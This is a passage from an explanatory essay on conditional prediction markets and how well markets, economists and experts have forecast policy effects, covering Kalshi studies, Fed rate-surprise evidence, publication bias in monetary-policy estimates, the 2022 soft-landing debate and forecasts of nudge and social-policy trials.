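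That is roughly what happened. US shares reached their lowest close of 2003 on March 11, just over a week before the invasion (Elfenbein, *Stocks and War*, 2011). The article's summary, reprinted in the blog post *Betting on Policy* (2009), reports that the war's immediate consequences were better than expected. The industries and countries that had suffered most from war news then recovered. The summary also reports that the link between the contract and other prices held in later data. These checks suggest that the researchers had measured investors' beliefs correctly. They cannot show whether those beliefs were right, because nobody knows what shares would have done in 2003 without an invasion.

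The contract was also an imperfect measure of the chance of war. If Saddam had agreed to go into exile, it would have paid $100 and the price of oil would probably have fallen. Some news may also have affected the oil price directly. Evidence of hidden weapons, for example, would have made war more likely but also made Iraq look more dangerous to its oil-producing neighbours. But the contract moved closely with a journalist's published odds of war, which suggests that most of its movement reflected that risk.

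Steve Forbes ran for the 1996 Republican nomination on a flat tax that would have ended the tax exemption for interest on municipal bonds, which US states and cities issue. As Wolfers and Zitzewitz recount, Joel Slemrod and Timothy Greimel found that when Forbes's price in the nomination market was higher, interest rates on these bonds were higher relative to others, as would be expected if investors feared losing the exemption. This gave a sensible estimate of the policy's effect, but Forbes lost, so nobody could observe the actual effect.

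### How accurate is Kalshi?

Kalshi's contracts on inflation, jobs and interest rates are closer to what a central bank would need. The ones that researchers have studied are not conditional on a policy, and most concern official figures due within a few months. Their forecasting record still matters, because similar traders would forecast the same figures in a conditional market.

Diercks and colleagues compared Kalshi with Bloomberg's survey of forecasters for economic data, and with interest-rate futures for the policy rate. Futures are contracts whose price reflects the average rate that investors expect. The table gives the average size of the miss since 2022, in percentage points, using prices from the day of each release or decision:

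| | Survey or futures | Kalshi mean | Kalshi median | Kalshi's most likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Policy rate | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Kalshi's forecasts of annual inflation were slightly better, although the difference in the average miss was significant only at the 10% level. The differences for core inflation and unemployment were not significant.

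The zeros in the last row mean that Kalshi's most likely outcome was right at every meeting. They overstate its advantage over futures, which comes from one meeting. In September 2024 traders were split between a quarter-point and a half-point cut, and the outcome Kalshi priced as more likely was the half point, which the FOMC chose. Futures give an average, which falls between the two possible rates when traders are split, so it cannot be exactly right. Kalshi's own average missed by as much as the futures did.

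Diercks and colleagues also tested whether Kalshi's probabilities were accurate across the whole range of outcomes. If they were, the actual figure should land in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution a tenth of the time, and likewise for every other tenth. The forecasts for core inflation and the policy rate passed this test. Those for annual inflation and unemployment were borderline, because low figures came up slightly more often than the forecasts implied. Traders may have paid extra for contracts that pay out in bad times. If that premium were the same whatever the FOMC decided, it would cancel out when comparing prices under two policies.

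Separate forecasts, even accurate ones, cannot show how two outcomes are related. In April 2025, when news about trade policy raised fears of both high inflation and weak growth, Kalshi gave a probability for each, but Diercks and colleagues note that they had no way to measure the chance of both happening together. Similarly, if one contract implies a 40% chance of a rate cut and another implies a 50% chance of inflation below 3%, the chance of both could be anything from zero to 40%. The chance of low inflation *if* the FOMC cuts could therefore be anything from zero to 100%.

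Kalshi's prices show how traders expect the Fed to respond to the economy. When annual inflation came in 0.1 percentage points above the survey forecast, the expected policy rate at the next meeting rose by three to four basis points. In a simple comparison of averages, the expected rate moved four times as much after high inflation figures as after low ones. A surprise in the number of new jobs had no significant effect. Officials need this kind of estimate to interpret prices that both influence their decisions and reflect what traders expect them to decide. But it doesn't measure how policy affects inflation.

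### When the Fed surprises traders

In *The Effects of Monetary Policy on Macroeconomic Expectations*, Swanson, Wang and Wu (2025) used Kalshi to study how policy affects inflation, jobs and output. They collected every trade from July 2021 to January 2025 in contracts on the policy rate, monthly inflation, unemployment, new jobs and GDP. They calculated the figure traders expected from each day's closing prices, then looked at how those expectations changed on days when the Fed surprised investors.

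An expected rate rise should already be in the price, so only the unexpected part can move it. Swanson and colleagues measured that part from interest-rate futures, using a short window around each FOMC announcement. They separated surprises about the current policy rate from surprises about where it would be some nine months later. Their basic equation is:

change in expected figure = *λ*₁ × surprise in current rate + *λ*₂ × surprise in future rate + constant + error

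The constant differs by contract, and they estimated separate values of *λ* for FOMC announcements, speeches by the Fed chair and the published minutes of meetings. The table shows how a surprise of one full percentage point in an FOMC announcement changed expectations, with standard errors in parentheses. The GDP row uses the next release, and the others use later releases:

| Expected figure | Surprise in current rate | Surprise in future rate |
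|---|---|---|
| Inflation in one month, points | −0.83 (0.35) | −0.34 (0.18) |
| New jobs in one month | −245,000 (131,000) | −261,000 (106,000) |
| Unemployment rate, points | −2.9 (1.8) | −2.0 (1.3) |
| GDP growth, annual rate, points | +1.7 (2.7) | −0.1 (1.0) |

In response to higher interest rates, expected inflation and job growth fell, as standard economic models predict. Expectations for the very next inflation release showed no clear response, which makes sense because interest rates take time to affect prices. The results for GDP are too imprecise to be informative. Expected unemployment also fell, although higher rates should raise it, but this could be chance.

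The direction of the inflation result is more believable than its size. An unexpected quarter-point rise is estimated to lower expected inflation in a single month by 0.21 points, but in the Fed's FRB/US model, a one-point rise never lowers inflation by more than 0.08 points. Policy also had little time to work, because half of the daily observations on inflation contracts came within 56 days of settlement.

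Other versions of the calculation in the same study give much smaller effects. When Swanson and colleagues accounted for surprises in economic data, the estimate for the current rate fell from −0.83 to −0.25. When they also measured the interest-rate surprise over the whole day instead of a short window, it fell to −0.07 and was no longer significant, although the effect of surprises about future rates remained significant. All these estimates are negative, but the largest is more than ten times the smallest. With only 28 announcement days, a few unusual ones can make a large difference.

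The results for speeches show how large that difference can be. Expected GDP growth seemed to fall by 14 percentage points for each point by which a speech by the Fed chair unexpectedly raised near-term interest rates. Swanson and colleagues traced this to two days. On March 7, 2023, Jerome Powell's testimony to Congress raised expected rates by about 0.1 points, and expected growth fell by 1.2 points. On October 19, another speech lowered expected rates by only 0.01 points, and expected growth rose by a full point. Dividing such a large change in expected growth by such a small change in rates produces a very large estimate. Swanson and colleagues call the estimate "probably implausibly large" but think the reasons for it are genuine.

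Swanson and colleagues also combined all four economic measures and found that expectations fell when the Fed tightened unexpectedly. They don't mention reversing the sign for unemployment before combining the data, so this result may not be stronger evidence even though it uses more data. The sign matters because a fall in expected unemployment points to a stronger economy, while a fall in expected jobs points to a weaker one. If they didn't reverse it, some of the evidence against the usual view of monetary policy was counted in its favour.

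The bond market, which is far larger than Kalshi, offers another comparison. In *High Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality*, Nakamura and Steinsson (2013) studied how ordinary and inflation-protected US government bonds reacted to Fed announcements. The gap between their interest rates is roughly the inflation investors expect. A surprise that raised the two-year rate on ordinary bonds by 1.10 percentage points raised the rate on protected bonds by 1.06, so expected inflation barely moved. It fell modestly at horizons beyond three years. These results cover an earlier period and longer horizons than Kalshi's, but they are another reason to doubt that a surprise rate rise cuts inflation sharply within months.

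### Does a rate rise signal a strong economy?

Nakamura and Steinsson also found that professional forecasters *raised* their forecasts of economic growth after the Fed unexpectedly tightened policy. One explanation is the "Fed information effect", in which forecasters may assume that the Fed knows something they don't and read a rate rise as a sign that the economy is stronger than they thought. This matters for decision markets because it is the selection bias in the earlier interest-rate example, where a rise revealed strong demand and made traders expect more inflation.

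Michael Bauer and Eric Swanson have a different explanation. The forecasts come from a monthly survey. If a strong jobs report appears between two surveys, forecasters will expect more growth, and the Fed may raise rates by more than investors had expected. The forecasts and the rate surprise then rise together even if nobody learns anything from the Fed. According to Swanson and colleagues, Bauer and Swanson accounted for such news and found that the puzzling result reversed. They also found that the Fed's internal forecasts were no more accurate than the survey's.

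Daily price changes are a more direct test because they exclude most other news. On Kalshi, expected inflation and job growth fell after surprise tightening, so traders did not react as the forecasters seemed to. This is good evidence against an information effect strong enough to outweigh the normal effect of higher rates.

It also says something about how a decision market might have behaved at the same meetings. By the event-study formula, the price gap just before an announcement equals the change in the inflation forecast divided by the change in the chance of a rise. If the FOMC is choosing between a hold and a quarter-point rise, the surprise in the policy rate is 0.25 times the change in that chance, so:

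price gap = 0.25 × change in forecast / surprise in policy rate

The estimates for the current rate therefore imply a price gap of −0.02 to −0.21 points of monthly inflation for a quarter-point rise. In the earlier example, the gap was positive, at 1.1 points of annual inflation. Traders there thought a rise and a hold equally likely, so an ordinary contract would have jumped from 2.75% to 3.3% when the bank raised rates. Kalshi's prices moved the other way. A decision market on FOMC meetings in these years would probably have shown correctly that higher rates reduce inflation, but not by how much.

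This calculation assumes that traders learn only the size of the rate change. But the FOMC also publishes a statement and the chair holds a press conference, so some of the price movement may be a response to other news. A weaker information effect could still have made rate rises look less effective than they were. Swanson and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the effect might be large on a few dates even if small on average.

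The minutes that the FOMC publishes three weeks after each meeting provide some evidence for such an effect. They contain no new decision but describe what officials thought about the economy. When the minutes pushed interest rates up, traders expected *more* inflation, by 0.22 to 0.26 points in a month for each point of surprise. They also expected more jobs when the surprise was about future rates. Both responses suggest that traders learned the economy was stronger than they had thought. But expected unemployment also rose, which suggests the opposite. If the minutes contain useful news, publishing the Fed's view of the economy before a meeting could remove some selection bias from a decision market.

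### Betting on Powell's removal

Researchers can also look for connections between markets by following individual traders. The prediction market Polymarket runs on a blockchain, so anyone can see each account's trades. *Under Pressure?* (Eichengreen, Viswanath-Natraj and colleagues, 2025) matched accounts' bets on whether Powell would leave as Fed chair in 2025 with the same accounts' bets on interest rates and the economy. President Trump had repeatedly threatened to remove Powell and demanded lower rates. The price of a contract on Powell's departure ranged from about 10% to 35% between March and July.

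People who bet that Powell would leave also tended to bet on lower short-term interest rates. Eichengreen and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared accounts with similar trading volumes and profits. These people also expected higher long-term rates and a greater risk of recession, and were less likely to bet on low inflation. This fits a common argument that central banks should be independent because political pressure lowers borrowing costs now but raises inflation later.

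The study shows which beliefs go together, but not what traders thought Powell's removal would cause. A trader might have expected Trump to get his way on both Powell and interest rates without thinking that one depended on the other. Traders who expected a recession might have expected rate cuts under any chair.

A pair of conditional contracts could have addressed the effect more directly by forecasting long-term interest rates with and without Powell's removal. But their prices would still have reflected whatever might lead Trump to remove him, such as a weakening economy. Powell remained chair throughout 2025, so the exchange would have refunded all trades in the contract conditional on his removal.

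## How well have economists predicted the effects of interest-rate changes?

A conditional market on interest rates would compete with economists, who already forecast inflation and estimate how much a change in the policy rate affects it. These are different skills. Economists can check an inflation forecast a year later, but they can't directly check what a rate change did, because the economy follows only one path of rates. They have to infer the effect from past data, and their estimates of how a one-percentage-point rise affects prices range from almost nothing to a fall of three-quarters of a percent.

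### Forecasting inflation and forecasting an effect

Joe Gagnon of the Peterson Institute for International Economics tested how well bond markets, professional forecasters and households had predicted inflation, and found that all three were poor at predicting big changes (Mercatus Center, *Joe Gagnon on 25 Years of Excess Unemployment and the Phillips Curve*). Bond markets responded quickly once inflation began to rise, but they missed the turning points. Few people expected the surge that followed the pandemic, though Gagnon names Larry Summers and Olivier Blanchard among the exceptions. In 2022 Blanchard and Summers predicted that bringing inflation back down would require a large rise in unemployment, but inflation fell without one.

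Grading the second kind of forecast is harder. Suppose an economist expects inflation of 3.0% if the central bank holds its rate and 2.5% if it raises it. The bank raises the rate and inflation turns out to be 3.5%. The economist may still be right that the rise lowered inflation by half a point, since a jump in oil prices could have added a full point under either policy. Or there may have been no such shock, and the rise may have done the opposite of what the economist expected. The error has two parts:

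forecast error = error about inflation without the rise + error about the effect of the rise

Only the total is visible.

### The price puzzle

Economists usually estimate the effects of past rate changes with a vector autoregression (VAR), a set of equations that predict output, prices, the policy rate and sometimes a few other variables from the recent past of all of them. They treat the part of each rate change that the equations failed to predict as accidental, and trace what output and prices did over the following months. They need a further assumption to separate accidental changes from responses to that month's events, and often assume that a rate change cannot affect output or prices until the next period.

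Studies often find that prices rise soon after an interest-rate increase, an unexpected result called the price puzzle. *How to Solve the Price Puzzle* (Rusnák, Havránek and Horváth, 2011) collected about 1,000 estimates from 70 articles covering 31 countries. Half of the estimates showed higher prices three months after a rate rise, and in 15% of all cases the increase was statistically significant.

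In 1992, Christopher Sims proposed the standard explanation for why rate rises appear to cause inflation in vector autoregressions (VARs). Central banks raise rates when they expect inflation, and they often have information that the equations leave out. A rise made in response to coming inflation is then treated as random, and the inflation appears to result from it. The same selection bias can give a conditional market's price gap the wrong sign.

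Sims suggested adding commodity prices, which help to predict inflation. Other economists proposed other remedies. Rusnák and colleagues counted how often the puzzle remained after three months:

| Method | Estimates | Share showing the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| All methods | 208 | 50% |
| Commodity prices included | 125 | 49% |
| Output gap or time trend included | 33 | 24% |
| Data from a single monetary regime only | 64 | 38% |
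| Many data series condensed into a few | 11 | 73% |
| Rates and the economy allowed to affect each other at once | 60 | 33% |
| Direction of some effects assumed in advance | 31 | 10% |

Sims's remedy hardly changes the share. The method in the last row does best, but partly because some researchers who use it assume that prices fall.

A minority of economists think the "price puzzle", in which prices rise after an interest-rate increase, is a real effect. Firms borrow to pay for wages and materials, so a rate rise increases their costs, which they may pass on to customers. Marvin Barth and Valerie Ramey presented evidence for this "cost channel" in 2002. In later models of the United States and the euro area, it played only a minor role.

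### How large is the effect, and how long does it take?

Across the 70 articles, a one-point rise in interest rates lowered prices by 0.56% on average after three years, and prices were still falling then. But this average may reflect which results economists choose to report. Researchers who find that prices rose will suspect a mistake and try another version of the model, but they won't suspect one when they find a fall that is much too large.

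Rusnák and colleagues looked for selective reporting by comparing precise and imprecise estimates. If economists reported all their estimates, the imprecise ones would scatter evenly around the precise ones. Instead, the imprecise estimates were skewed towards large price falls, especially at longer horizons. After correcting for this, they found that prices rose slightly and then fell, with the largest fall, 0.02%, after 18 months. When they also adjusted for methods that economists commonly criticise, the largest fall was 0.33%, after only six months.

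The same 70 articles support three very different answers about both size and timing. Rusnák and colleagues prefer the third, but reaching it requires deciding which methods are flawed, and economists judge a method partly by whether it produces the price puzzle.

A much larger review followed in 2025. Enzinger, Gechert and colleagues, in *Interest rate hikes are less powerful in reducing inflation than conventional wisdom*, combined 4,871 estimated responses from 409 studies. They also found that selective reporting made monetary policy look stronger than it is. For a one-point rise, their results were:

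| | Simple average | Largest fall after correction | Unlikely to exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | −1% after two years | −0.25% | −0.5% |
| Price level | −0.75% after four to five years | −0.15% | −0.25% |

They estimate that a study finding a significant fall in output two years after a rate rise is about 35 times as likely to be published as one finding a significant increase. As a check, they ran the same tests on the response of the interest rate itself, which researchers have no reason to skew, and found no meaningful bias. Correcting for publication bias also raises the estimated ratio of lost output to lower prices from 1.3 to 1.7, which implies that disinflation reduces output more than the uncorrected estimates suggest.

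The corrected fall in output lies between the two FRB/US results, −0.1% and −0.4%, so the Fed's model implies effects of about this size. Published studies also exaggerate the effects of monetary policy in poorer countries. *Publication bias in the price effects of monetary policy* (2021) reviewed 43 studies of 32 emerging and developing economies and found strong bias, but also a genuine effect on prices.

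### Estimates from surprise announcements

Many economists now measure the surprise in a Fed announcement by how far interest-rate futures move in a short window around it, and then see what happens to the economy after positive and negative surprises. This avoids relying on a VAR to estimate which rate changes were not responses to the economy. The FOMC finishes its decision an hour or two before announcing it, so it cannot be reacting to price movements inside the window.

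However, rate changes that surprise investors may still be related to the state of the economy. *A Reassessment of Monetary Policy Surprises and High-Frequency Identification* (Bauer and Swanson, 2022) cites earlier work in which economic news and market data from before the announcement explained 10% to 40% of the variation in these surprises. As with the puzzling survey forecasts, Bauer and Swanson's explanation is that investors underestimated how strongly the Fed would respond to good news, so surprise rises tended to come when the economy was already strong. That makes a rise look less harmful to output than it is, and can even make it look inflationary.

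Bauer and Swanson removed the part of each surprise that earlier data could explain. They also added speeches, testimony and press conferences by the Fed chair, which doubled the number of events. The estimated effects on the economy became up to four times as large as those from the raw surprises, and the price puzzle disappeared. The effects on bond and share prices hardly changed. Studies of how markets respond within minutes, including the Kalshi studies, are therefore more reliable than studies that use the same surprises to explain output a year later.

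Bauer and Swanson's correction makes the estimated effects larger because it fixes a flaw within studies that hides part of the effect, while Enzinger and colleagues' correction makes them smaller because it allows for studies that economists never publish. Both errors can exist at once. When Enzinger and colleagues looked only at studies based on surprise announcements, the corrected fall in output was about 1%, four times the figure for all studies, but the fall in prices was still 0.15%. The evidence for a small effect on prices is therefore more consistent than the evidence for a small effect on output.

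### Asking people what a rate rise would do

A conditional market would collect people's beliefs about the effects of interest-rate changes, which a survey has already measured. *Subjective Models of the Macroeconomy* (Andre, Pizzinelli and colleagues, 2021) surveyed about 2,200 people representative of the US population and about 1,100 experts, mostly academic economists. Each person considered two of four hypothetical shocks to the economy, one of which was a change in the policy rate.

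Respondents forecast unemployment in 12 months and inflation over those 12 months, first assuming that the Fed left its rate at 2.5% and then assuming that it unexpectedly raised the rate to 3%. (Others considered a cut, and the researchers reversed the sign of their answers.) The difference between the two forecasts is each person's estimate of the effect, regardless of where they thought the economy was heading. The instructions specified that the Fed had not changed its view of the economy, so that respondents would not treat the rise as news about the economy. This instruction removes selection bias by assumption, which a real market cannot do.

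| Effect of a half-point rise | Experts | Households |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation falls | 67% | 30% |
| Inflation rises | 22% | 57% |
| Unemployment rises | 72% | 51% |
| Unemployment falls | 15% | 33% |
| Average change in inflation, points | −0.15 | +0.17 |

(The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures for experts' answers about inflation, 72% and 19%.) Only 55% of experts and 11% of households gave the full textbook answer, that inflation would fall and unemployment would rise.

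Very few households seem to have misread the question as describing a Fed response to inflation. When Andre and colleagues asked people in a later survey what they had been thinking about, households were more likely than experts to mention the cost channel, while experts tended to recall textbook accounts in which higher rates reduce spending. Prompting households to think about demand lowered their inflation forecasts, which suggests that many were forming their views as they answered.

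The experts' average was close to published estimates, but they learned from that literature, so the agreement is not independent evidence. Scaled to a one-point rise, their answer doubles to a fall of 0.30 points in the first year, twice the *total* fall in prices that Enzinger and colleagues found after correction. If published estimates are exaggerated, experts who know the literature well will exaggerate too.

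### The soft-landing dispute

The rate rises of 2022 and 2023 were a test of an unusually clear disagreement among economists over how many people would lose work as the Fed brought inflation down. When the Fed began raising its policy rate in March 2022, core inflation had reached 6.2%, and employers had about two vacancies for every unemployed person. The Fed wanted to lower inflation by reducing the number of vacancies.

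Benigno and Eggertsson, in *Revisiting the Phillips and Beveridge Curves*, cite a leading estimate that unemployment must rise by 2.9 percentage points to lower inflation by one point. At that rate, cutting core inflation from 6.2% to 2% would raise unemployment by 12.2 points.

Blanchard, Domash and Summers were less pessimistic, but still expected "substantial unemployment pain". As Horwich (2022) recounts in *U.S. job matching holds up, keeping a soft landing in sight*, they calculated that the labour market had become 20% worse at matching workers with jobs since the pandemic. They added that since the 1950s vacancies had never come down without a significant rise in unemployment. Their model takes the number of people hired each month as given, so if employers advertise fewer jobs, more people must be unemployed. In Benigno and Eggertsson's reconstruction of the model, unemployment had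 to rise from under 4% to 5.8% to bring vacancies down to one per unemployed person.

Andrew Figura, a Fed economist, and Christopher Waller, a member of the FOMC, replied in July 2022. Figura and Waller (2022), in *What does the Beveridge curve tell us about the likelihood*, of a soft landing, used a standard equation for the unemployment rate at which as many people find work as lose it:

*U* = *s* / [*s* + *μ*(*V*/*U*)^*σ*]

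Here *U* is the unemployment rate, *V* the vacancy rate, *s* the share of workers who become unemployed each month, *μ* how well the market matches people to jobs, and *σ* how much vacancies matter for finding work. With their values (*s* = 1.1%, *μ* = 0.27, *σ* = 0.3), a vacancy rate of 7% gives unemployment of 3.1%. Cutting vacancies to their pre-pandemic level of 4.6% raises unemployment to 3.7%, and a second cut of the same size, to 2.2%, raises it to 4.9%. The first cut raises unemployment much less because, when employers are competing for very few workers, many of the vacancies would have stayed empty anyway.

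The prediction came with a condition, which was that employers must not start laying off many more people. The table shows how much unemployment would rise as vacancies fell from 7% to 4.6%, across the values of *μ* and *σ* that Figura and Waller considered:

| Increase in the rate of job loss | Rise in unemployment, points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| 10% | 1.1 to 2.2 |
| 25% | 1.9 to 3.6 |
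| 50%, as in 2007–2009 | 3.2 to 6.0 |

They expected a rise of about one point or less and acknowledged that this would be unprecedented. Other economists were divided. Money and Banking's *Can vacancies plunge without a significant rise of unemployment* called a large fall in inflation without a recession "highly unlikely", while Bok, Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues (2022) saw a "meaningful possibility" of such a fall in *Finding a Soft Landing along the Beveridge Curve*. The advocacy group Employ America wrote in *The argument for a recession is built on weak links* that the case for a dramatic rise in unemployment stood on "poor empirical footing".

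### What happened

By July 2023 the Fed had raised its policy rate by 5.25 percentage points. In *What Does the Beveridge Curve Tell Us about the Likelihood of Soft Landings?* (2024), Figura and Waller compared their prediction for unemployment with what happened. The vacancy rate had fallen by a little over 20% from its peak. Their model implied that unemployment should have risen by 0.6 percentage points by September 2023, but it had risen by only 0.2. They attribute the difference to job losses, which had edged down when they expected no change.

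Annual consumer price inflation fell from 9.1% in June 2022 to 3.0% in June 2024. By then there were 1.2 vacancies per unemployed person, and unemployment was 4.1%. The reconstructed curve of Blanchard, Domash and Summers implies unemployment of about 5.1% at that ratio. Figura and Waller were therefore much closer in predicting how much unemployment would rise as vacancies fell.

It is less clear that Figura and Waller had the better model. Benigno and Eggertsson, who had also predicted a soft landing, traced the dispute largely to one number, which measures how much hiring depends on the number of unemployed people rather than on vacancies. Published estimates run from 0.28 to 0.72. They used 0.32 to reconstruct the pessimists' forecast and 0.66 to reconstruct Figura and Waller's. With 0.5 in both models, the forecasts were nearly identical. When they swapped the two original values, the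 pessimists' model predicted a soft landing and Figura and Waller's predicted a hard one.

Earlier episodes do not settle the question either. Benigno and Eggertsson argue that the labour market also adjusted mainly through falling vacancies after earlier severe labour shortages, including those during the Korean and Vietnam wars. But they follow those two episodes only until the number of vacancies equalled the number of unemployed people, in 1953 and early 1970. In both cases, a recession raised unemployment to about 6% within roughly a year. Figura and Waller have better evidence from the recent period, since vacancies also fell with little change in unemployment across US regions and in other rich countries.

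The outcome is even weaker evidence about the effect of interest rates, because neither side's equation contains an interest rate. Both equations predict how unemployment changes when vacancies fall. Neither estimates how many vacancies disappeared because of the Fed, or how much of the fall in inflation resulted from that. Supply problems were easing at the same time. In a numerical example, Benigno and Eggertsson attribute about a quarter of the rise in core inflation to supply shocks, and calculate that once these faded, suitable tightening could bring inflation down to about 2.5% with no loss of output.

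Estimates from past data leave a wide range for how much the Fed contributed to the disinflation. Multiplying Enzinger and colleagues' corrected average by the Fed's 5.25-point rate increase gives a fall in the price level of about 0.8%, which would make the Fed a minor cause. Their uncorrected average gives a fall of almost 4%, spread over four to five years. These figures may not apply, because both come mainly from small, unexpected rate changes that faded within about two years. The Fed announced a long campaign of rate increases, and may have kept inflation down partly by convincing people that it would not let prices rise out of control.

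### What a conditional market would have to beat

For an ordinary FOMC meeting, existing estimates already provide a free alternative to a market forecast. Dividing the corrected averages for a one-point rise by four implies that a quarter-point rise lowers output by about 0.06% and the price level by about 0.04%. A market might produce different figures, but no feasible number of meetings would show which were right.

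Traders would first have to predict correctly whether a rate rise increases or reduces inflation. A half-point rate rise would add $1.70 to the price of an inflation contract that pays $10 per percentage point of inflation if traders thought like the households in the survey, but subtract $1.50 if they thought like the experts. Better-informed traders could bet against the households' view, but they would profit slowly because other shocks decide most of the bets.

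A market is more likely to add information when conditions are unusual, because traders can allow for a labour market with two vacancies per unemployed person and an average over 409 studies cannot. In July 2022 an exchange could have offered a contract on the unemployment rate when the number of vacancies fell to the number of unemployed people, with a refund if that did not happen by a set date. At $10 per percentage point, the contract would have been worth $58 on the reconstructed forecast of Blanchard, Domash and Summers and $45 on Benigno and Eggertsson's. The $13 difference is too large for trading costs to hide, and the result would have shown whether traders had judged the dispute better than the economists in it.

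Such a contract depends on the state of the labour market, though, not on the FOMC's decisions. To learn what its own rate rises would do, the Fed would have needed contracts conditional on a high or a low path for the policy rate. It was most likely to choose the high path if inflation persisted, so the contracts' prices could have reproduced the price puzzle, in which rate rises appear to raise inflation.

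## How well have experts predicted the effects of crime and social policies?

Unlike a central bank, a city can test a new letter or a course of therapy by randomly choosing who receives it and comparing the recipients with everyone else. Such a trial measures the policy's causal effect, so researchers can collect forecasts beforehand and score them against the result. Most of these forecasts concern letters, payments and training programmes. Few concern crime, and the best-known predictions about crime were never tied to a trial.

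### Predicting how hard people will work

DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, gave nearly 10,000 people recruited online a deliberately dull task, which was to press the "a" and "b" keys in turn as many times as they could in ten minutes. The task had 18 versions, which differed in essentially one paragraph of instructions. Some offered a bonus for every 100 points, and others tried to motivate people without money, for instance by comparing them with their peers. About 550 people did each version, enough to measure the differences precisely. DellaVigna and Pope then showed 208 academics the results of three versions with different bonuses and asked them to forecast the other 15. The researchers did not look at the full results until they had collected the forecasts.

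The academics' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was also closer to the truth than the forecasts of 96% of the individual academics. Averaging just five forecasts improved accuracy a great deal. On several individual versions of the task, however, most of the academics were more accurate than the average.

Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and neither citations nor earlier work on the topic made any difference, although the academics had expected both citations and field to matter. People who had forecast other versions of the task well tended to be more accurate, especially among students and online workers.

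Lay people predicted the number of points less accurately than academics did, but ranked the versions just as well. The online workers' average ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ranking, compared with 0.83 for the academics. Many lay people guessed too low for every version, which made their forecasts of the number of points inaccurate without changing the order.

A simple model explains both results. Suppose each forecast equals the truth plus an error *b* that everyone shares plus a personal error with standard deviation *σ*. If the personal errors are independent, the average of *n* forecasts has:

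mean squared error = *b*² + *σ*²/*n*

If the shared error *b* is 2.6 percentage points and the standard deviation of personal errors *σ* is 4, one forecaster typically misses by 4.8 points, an average of ten by 2.9 and an average of a thousand by 2.6. Averaging more forecasts shrinks the personal errors but not the shared one. In a comparison of two policies, the shared error cancels out of the price gap only if traders overrate both policies by the same amount. If they double every effect, they will rank the policies correctly but exaggerate the gap.

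### Government nudges

A nudge changes how a choice is presented, such as through a simpler form or a reminder, without banning any option or significantly changing the financial incentives. Nudges have had much smaller average effects in government trials than in trials published in academic journals. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) collected 26 published trials, in which the average nudge raised the share of people who took the intended action by 8.7 percentage points. It also analyzed the complete records of two units that run such trials for US federal and local governments. Across those 126 trials, which involved over 23 million people, the average effect was 1.4 points.

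Before publishing, they asked 237 researchers, officials and others to predict the government figure. The median forecast was 4 points. Experience made a large difference:

| Forecasters | Number | Median forecast, points |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who had run no field experiments | 86 | 5.0 |
| Researchers who had run at least five | 42 | 3.5 |
| Staff of nudge units | 28 | 1.95 |
| Measured effect | | 1.4 |

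A forecast of zero for every nudge would have missed by 1.4 points, less than the median forecaster's miss of 2.6. On the journal studies, the staff of nudge units were less accurate than forecasters overall, so they were not better judges of nudges in general. They predicted 3.3 points and the median for all forecasters was 6, while the studies reported 8.7. Each group seems to have generalised from the trials it knew.

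Selective publication probably explains the researchers' mistake. The typical treatment group in the journal trials had 484 people, against about 10,000 in the government ones, and a small trial produces a significant result only when the estimated effect is large. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that researchers wrote up and published trials without a significant result only about a tenth of the time. In the working paper, they thought this selection could explain the whole gap between 8.7 and 1.4 percentage points. In the published version of 2022, they put its share at about 70% and attributed most of the rest to differences between the nudges. The literature on the effects of interest rates has the same problem, but economists have no complete set of trials like the 126 from government to correct it.

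Forecasters showed no clear ability to rank nudges by their effects here either. Each person also predicted the effects of three nudges from a set of 14. The median forecasts tended to be higher for nudges with larger true effects, but the correlation was so weak that it could be due to chance, and experienced forecasters did no better. With only 14 nudges, this is weak evidence either way.

### Choosing between two policies

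An official rarely needs to know the exact size of an effect if one policy is clearly better than another. In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis tested whether academics could predict which policy would work better, using seven large trials in Sweden, Kenya, Jordan and the United States. The trials included cash transfers, psychotherapy, wage subsidies and vaccination campaigns. Otis had 9,295 forecasts from 863 academics and 161 comparisons between two policies tested on the same outcome.

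One comparison came from Sweden, where researchers tried to raise the number of people who took a COVID-19 vaccine. A payment of about $24 raised it by just over four percentage points, and information about the vaccine's safety and efficacy by 0.7. Otis drew groups of various sizes at random from the 52 experts who had made forecasts, averaged each group's predictions, and counted how often the average favoured the payment:

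| | One expert | Ten experts | Thirty experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment or information in Sweden | 55% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| All 161 comparisons | 65% | 82% | 86% |

When Otis kept only the pairs whose effects differed significantly, groups of ten were right 88% of the time and groups of thirty 92%.

In the Swedish figures, averaging the experts' forecasts did much better than a majority vote would be expected to. If nine experts are each right 55% of the time, their majority vote will be right only about 62% of the time. Averaging probably did better because the experts who favoured the payment expected it to win by a lot, while those who favoured information expected a narrow result. Unlike a vote, an average takes account of how strong each opinion is, and a market price works more like an average in this respect.

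The 161 comparisons behind Otis's percentages come from seven trials, and many share a policy, so they are not independent tests. Larger groups also get closer to the opinion of the whole pool of experts, which makes them wrong more often when that opinion is wrong. Individual experts did well at comparing psychotherapy with cash in Kenya, but no better than chance at comparing ways to get Americans to wear masks.

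Averages can miss the direction of an effect altogether. Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025), in *Predicting Social Science Results*, recall an experiment in which researchers handed in "lost" wallets in cities around the world and waited to see who would contact the owner:

| | No money | $13 | $94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast of wallets returned | 69% | 69% | 66% |
| Wallets returned | 39% | 57% | 66% |

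The economists expected people to be slightly less likely to return a wallet that held more money, but people were much more likely to return it. The economists' forecast of the return rate for the $94 wallet was exactly right, so anyone who checked only that figure would have concluded that they understood honesty well.

### A hundred projects, and a few markets

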